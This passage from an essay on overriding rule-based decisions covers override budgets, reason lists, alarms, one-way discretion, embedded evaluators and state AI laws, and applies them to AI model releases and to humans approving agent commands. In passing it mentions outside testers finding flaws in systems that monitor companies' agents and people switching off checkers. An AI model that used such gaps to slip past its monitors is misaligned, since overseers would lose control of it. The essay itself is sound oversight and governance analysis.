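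gain now ≥ *V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1)

Here *τ* is the number of decisions left, including this one, and *k* is the number of overrides left. *V* is the total benefit she can expect from the decisions still to come. The right-hand side is therefore the extra benefit she can expect from having one more override later.

With two decisions and one override, that value is the average gain from overriding the second decision. Suppose, to use invented figures, that overriding would gain nothing in half of all cases, 2 units in 40% and 20 units in 10%. The average is 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.8, so she should pass up a gain of 2 on the first decision and wait. If the possible gains were instead 5 units in 40% of cases and 8 in 10%, the average would still be 2.8, but she should take a gain of 5 on the first decision.

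Multiplying every gain by 100 would change neither answer. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for any number of decisions and overrides. How often the caseworker should override depends on the relative sizes of the gains. If a few cases matter far more than the rest, she should save her overrides for them.

A budget thus makes an official choose among cases. But a cap can only do harm in the model, because the caseworker always knows what an override would gain and never makes things worse. The argument for a cap depends on officials making mistakes. The reviewer in the earlier override test corrected 50 of the rule's 100 errors in 1,000 cases but added 90 of her own, leaving 140. With only 50 overrides, she would beat the rule only if her confidence were a good guide to her accuracy. If she picked them at random from her original overrides, she would correct about 18 errors and add 32, leaving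 114. If she kept them for the cases she felt surest about and was right in 35 of the 50, she would leave 80.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with placements in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. The city's caseworkers had no formula to follow and no cap on overrides, so the researchers fitted a simple decision tree to the placements and counted departures from it as overrides. Caseworkers were less likely to override the tree by sending a household to an emergency shelter when more places in transitional housing had recently become free. This fits the idea that people ration their overrides, though the researchers treat it only as a consistency check. Overrides were also more common on Mondays, but a backlog of harder cases from the weekend could explain that. The study can't show what would happen if an agency imposed a cap.

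One likely problem is that unused overrides expire at the end of the period. In the model, the caseworker should use her last override on the final decision if it brings any gain, however small. A less accurate official might use up her remaining overrides on weak cases, much as departments spend leftover money in the last month of the year.

A budget for overrides makes more sense for agents' commands than for major releases. An AI developer with four major releases a year would have too few cases to choose among, and might use its one permitted override on the launch it least wanted to delay. With agents, a company could let each programmer approve three commands a week that an automatic checker had blocked. The limit would give programmers a reason to read a command before approving it.

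### Listed reasons and override alarms

An institution can also accept overrides only for reasons on a closed list, as Texas's parole board once did. This stops officials from citing a reason so general that it fits every case. It can also stop them from counting a fact twice, as federal probation officers may have done with substance abuse.

But a broken leg is unlikely to be on any list. An official who learns of one must either follow a score she knows is wrong or tick the nearest reason, which makes the records false. An "other" box solves this but may become everyone's usual answer. An agency could require a second signature for that box and review the entries each year to see which reasons to add to the list.

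A closed list of accepted reasons can work for a single AI release, because anyone can check the stated reason against it. The list could include "the test contained errors, and we repaired it" and leave out "a competitor has released a similar model." The developer would have to write the list before it had the test results.

An override alarm triggers a review when officials depart from a rule too often. Compliance Action (1999), a publication for bank compliance staff, reported that US bank examiners were said to check a lender for discrimination if it overrode credit scores in more than 10% of cases. This informal threshold was not in the written examination procedures, and the publication warned lenders not to assume that staying below it was safe. It suggested that banks start their own audit at 5% or less, look for patterns by branch and by loan officer, and check whether loans approved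 despite a failing score made up a disproportionate share of the bad ones.

That last check matters most because the override rate alone can mislead, especially when there are few decisions. Suppose 20 officers each handle 50 applications, with a 5% chance of overriding each one. The chance that at least one officer's override rate will exceed 10% by luck is about 54%. If a release panel makes four decisions a year, a single override would put its rate at 25%.

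Agent permissions involve enough decisions for the alarm to monitor, but it would have to detect the opposite fault, approving requests without reading them. A programmer who has approved 500 requests in a row may be working with a very reliable agent or may have stopped reading. Her employer could test this by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request and checking whether she refuses it.

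### Letting reviewers refuse but not allow

Under one-way discretion, reviewers may refuse what the rule would allow but may not approve what it would refuse. This suits decisions such as AI releases, where people are under pressure to approve and a wrongful approval does much more harm than a needless refusal. It also needs no statistics, so it can work for a single decision.

Its cost appears when the rule is too strict. Suppose a rule refuses 400 requests, of which 300 were harmless, and a wrongful approval does ten times the harm of a needless refusal. Under one-way discretion all 300 needless refusals stand, for 300 units of harm. A reviewer with the power to approve might rescue half of the harmless requests and wrongly approve a tenth of the 100 dangerous ones. The harm would then be

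150 × 1 + 10 × 10 = 250

The ban on permissive overrides makes the outcome 50 units worse here, even with wrongful approvals weighted so heavily, and the institution may never discover this loss. People also have more reason to get around the rule: a programmer may switch off the checker, or a developer may rewrite its threshold. One-way discretion therefore needs a separate, working procedure for relaxing a rule that is too strict.

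A one-way rule also has to allow discretion in the direction that suits the problem. Alabama's parole board mostly used its discretion to refuse parole, so limiting that discretion to refusals would have changed very little. A one-way rule there would have to let the board grant parole to applicants with bad scores but not refuse it to those with good ones.

### Discretion for reviewers with a good record

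Angelova and colleagues found that about a tenth of bail judges outperformed the score, and that judges who did well in one period tended to do well in the next. An institution could therefore let its best reviewers override the rule and make everyone else follow it.

Good reviewers are hard to identify. Suppose an ordinary reviewer's overrides are correct 50% of the time and a good reviewer's 60%. An agency that wants an 80% chance of recognising the good reviewer, and a 5% chance of mistaking an ordinary reviewer for a good one, needs about 150 overrides with known outcomes from each reviewer. A reviewer who overrides 14% of cases would have to decide more than 1,000 cases to reach that number. A release panel that overrode its rule four times a year would need nearly 40 years, during which its members and the models would change. The panel would also never learn whether the models it held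 back would have done harm.

Panel members could build a track record by forecasting the answers to smaller questions, such as whether outside testers will find a way past a model's safeguards within a month. That would show who forecasts well in general, though someone who predicts test results accurately might still misjudge the risk of a rare catastrophe.

An employer that has no record of how well people judge AI agents' requests can create one by planting dangerous requests as tests. It can then let only the people who catch them approve risky commands. The employer would have to repeat the tests, because Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

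### Separating the judges from the beneficiaries

Pay affects how people use their judgement, as the American bank found when it gave loan officers a bonus for lending. When an AI developer has to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, it could reduce this risk by leaving the decision to people whose pay, shares and promotion don't depend on a launch.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a typical process in which internal teams assess both a model's capabilities and its safeguards. Outsiders may then check how the teams did the work and whether their conclusions follow. The people who know a model best usually work for its developer and may own shares in the company. A fully independent panel would know less and would depend on those employees for its evidence. One compromise is to let employees present the case while others decide.

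Separation helps little if the people who want the release can change the threshold. Delaying amendments would address that. For example, a developer could promise that any change loosening its framework takes effect only after six months, while stricter rules apply at once.

An episode at Anthropic shows how such a delay might fall short. In 2023 the company grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it had a model at ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a revision in October 2024 changed how the levels worked, and in May 2025 the company released its first ASL-3 model without the full definition it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and later that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete pointed out that the original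 promise also covered tests for warning signs.

The release came about seven months after the revision, so a six-month delay would have changed nothing. Clearer notice might have helped more, because the main version history did not mention that the promise had been dropped, and readers could find the change only in a marked-up PDF. A stronger rule would keep the old terms in force for the next major model, however long it took to arrive. Either rule works for rare decisions, but the developer could still repeal it unless an outside party enforced it.

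### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a developer's own framework partly enforceable. The law applies most fully to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). They must write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and review it every year. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report summarising its capabilities and safety assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

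The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about compliance. For the smallest company in this group, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Members of the public can't sue over a breach of the framework. Employees who report serious dangers have legal protection against retaliation, which matters because they may be the only people who know the company ignored its own rule.

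Under SB 53, developers write the rules that bind them, so a vague promise, like the one in dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, is legally safer than a precise one. The law also doesn't make developers wait before amending those rules. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, they must report major changes to a framework within 30 days.

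SB 53 also does not require outside audits. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, had included them in an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener said that audits could return under the next governor and that, after a month, it was too soon to judge the law. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California has since recommended further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

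Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of whether large developers have followed their frameworks. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the governor signed the law in July 2026, and the audits begin on 1 January 2028. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will receive the full reports, and the public will receive a redacted summary. A ban on material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or compliance takes effect a year before the audits begin.

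An audit of this kind could have caught Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India, which went ahead before the required review. Such an audit is less useful where company leaders must judge under the framework whether safeguards are sufficient, because an auditor can confirm that they made a judgement but may have no standard for calling it wrong.

### Embedded evaluators

Developers have also volunteered for outside evaluation. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Later that month, six companies signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

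Anthropic has gone further in carrying out the pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, by 15 October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture were off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

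Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners answer to a government, whereas Anthropic chooses its evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company wants evaluators who own no stake in it and don't depend on it financially. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, doesn't easily fit that description. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

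OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short. Apollo's team stays four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single large training run. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what an outsider would most need to know to detect any erosion of them.

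Outside testers can find faults that insiders have missed, even in short visits. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outside testers found new vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor the companies' own agents. But the list also shows that outside review can be slow. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. Criticism that arrives two months later is too late to stop the current decision, though it can improve the next one. Embedding evaluators in the company should shorten the delay, because they can watch a decision as the company makes it.

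### Logging and random assignment

To find out whether overrides help, an institution needs to store the rule's answer and the facts behind it before any reviewer opens the file. It should also keep every later edit, since changes like those the European loan officers made would otherwise stay hidden. The reviewer then records her decision and reason, and someone adds the outcome when it becomes known.

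When an official overrides a rule to refuse someone, the record doesn't show how that person would have turned out. An institution can find out by sometimes following the rule instead. Suppose a bank's officers want to refuse 400 applicants who passed the score, and the bank lends to a random 100 of them anyway. If those borrowers default about as often as others with the same scores, the officers' judgment added nothing to the score. A default rate three times as high would suggest that the officers had noticed a real risk the score missed. A bank can absorb the losses from this experiment, but a parole board could hardly release a random sample of people it believed to be dangerous.

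*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) describes a problem with testing the effect of showing people a score. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, one judge saw a risk score for even-numbered cases and none for odd-numbered ones. The usual analysis of such a trial assumes that seeing a score in one case doesn't affect how the judge treats another. But a judge who sees scores only half the time may ignore them to stay consistent across cases.

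In a simple version of their model, a judge who disagrees with the score follows it with probability

*b* + *a* × (share of cases in which she sees a score)

Suppose *b* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.6, and that always following the score would raise the detention rate by 10 percentage points. A judge who sees the score in half of her cases follows it with probability 0.5, so the trial measures an effect of 5 points. If the court then shows her the score in every case, the probability rises to 0.8 and the effect to 8 points, so the trial would have underestimated the policy's effect by 3 points.

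Showing scores in only half of the cases can also make the policy look more effective than it would be, if judges tire of frequent high-risk warnings. Raji and Liu recommend also randomising by judge, so that some judges see scores in every case and others in none. When they simulated this with the Dane County data, the estimated effect for one group of defendants changed by as much as tenfold. The simulated judges behaved as the model assumed, though, so the result only shows how large the problem could be. Randomising by judge also requires enough judges that the differences between them don't obscure the effect of the score.

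Companies can run such experiments on agent permissions cheaply. They could randomly assign some programmers to individual permission prompts and others to automated review, plant the same test requests in both groups, and compare how many are approved and how much time each group loses.

### What a release panel can test

Developers have too few releases to learn anything by randomising them, but they can test their panels in other ways. Before the results arrive, staff can write down what decision each result would lead to, and an embedded evaluator can hold the document. Any later departure from it is then visible as an override, even if the framework is vague.

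A developer can also measure how much its decision depends on who makes it. Manchanda and colleagues did this for Harris County's magistrates by matching similar bail cases. A single magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. A developer could give the same evidence to two panels that don't confer. If they often disagreed about whether a model had reached a threshold, the threshold would be too vague to constrain the decision. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the threshold is clear, because both panels might overlook the same problem or want to launch the model.

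Finally, the developer could secretly include a deliberately flawed safety case among the real ones, as Dawes hid weak applicants in his department's pile. If the panel approved it, the developer would learn before a disaster that its review was only a formality.
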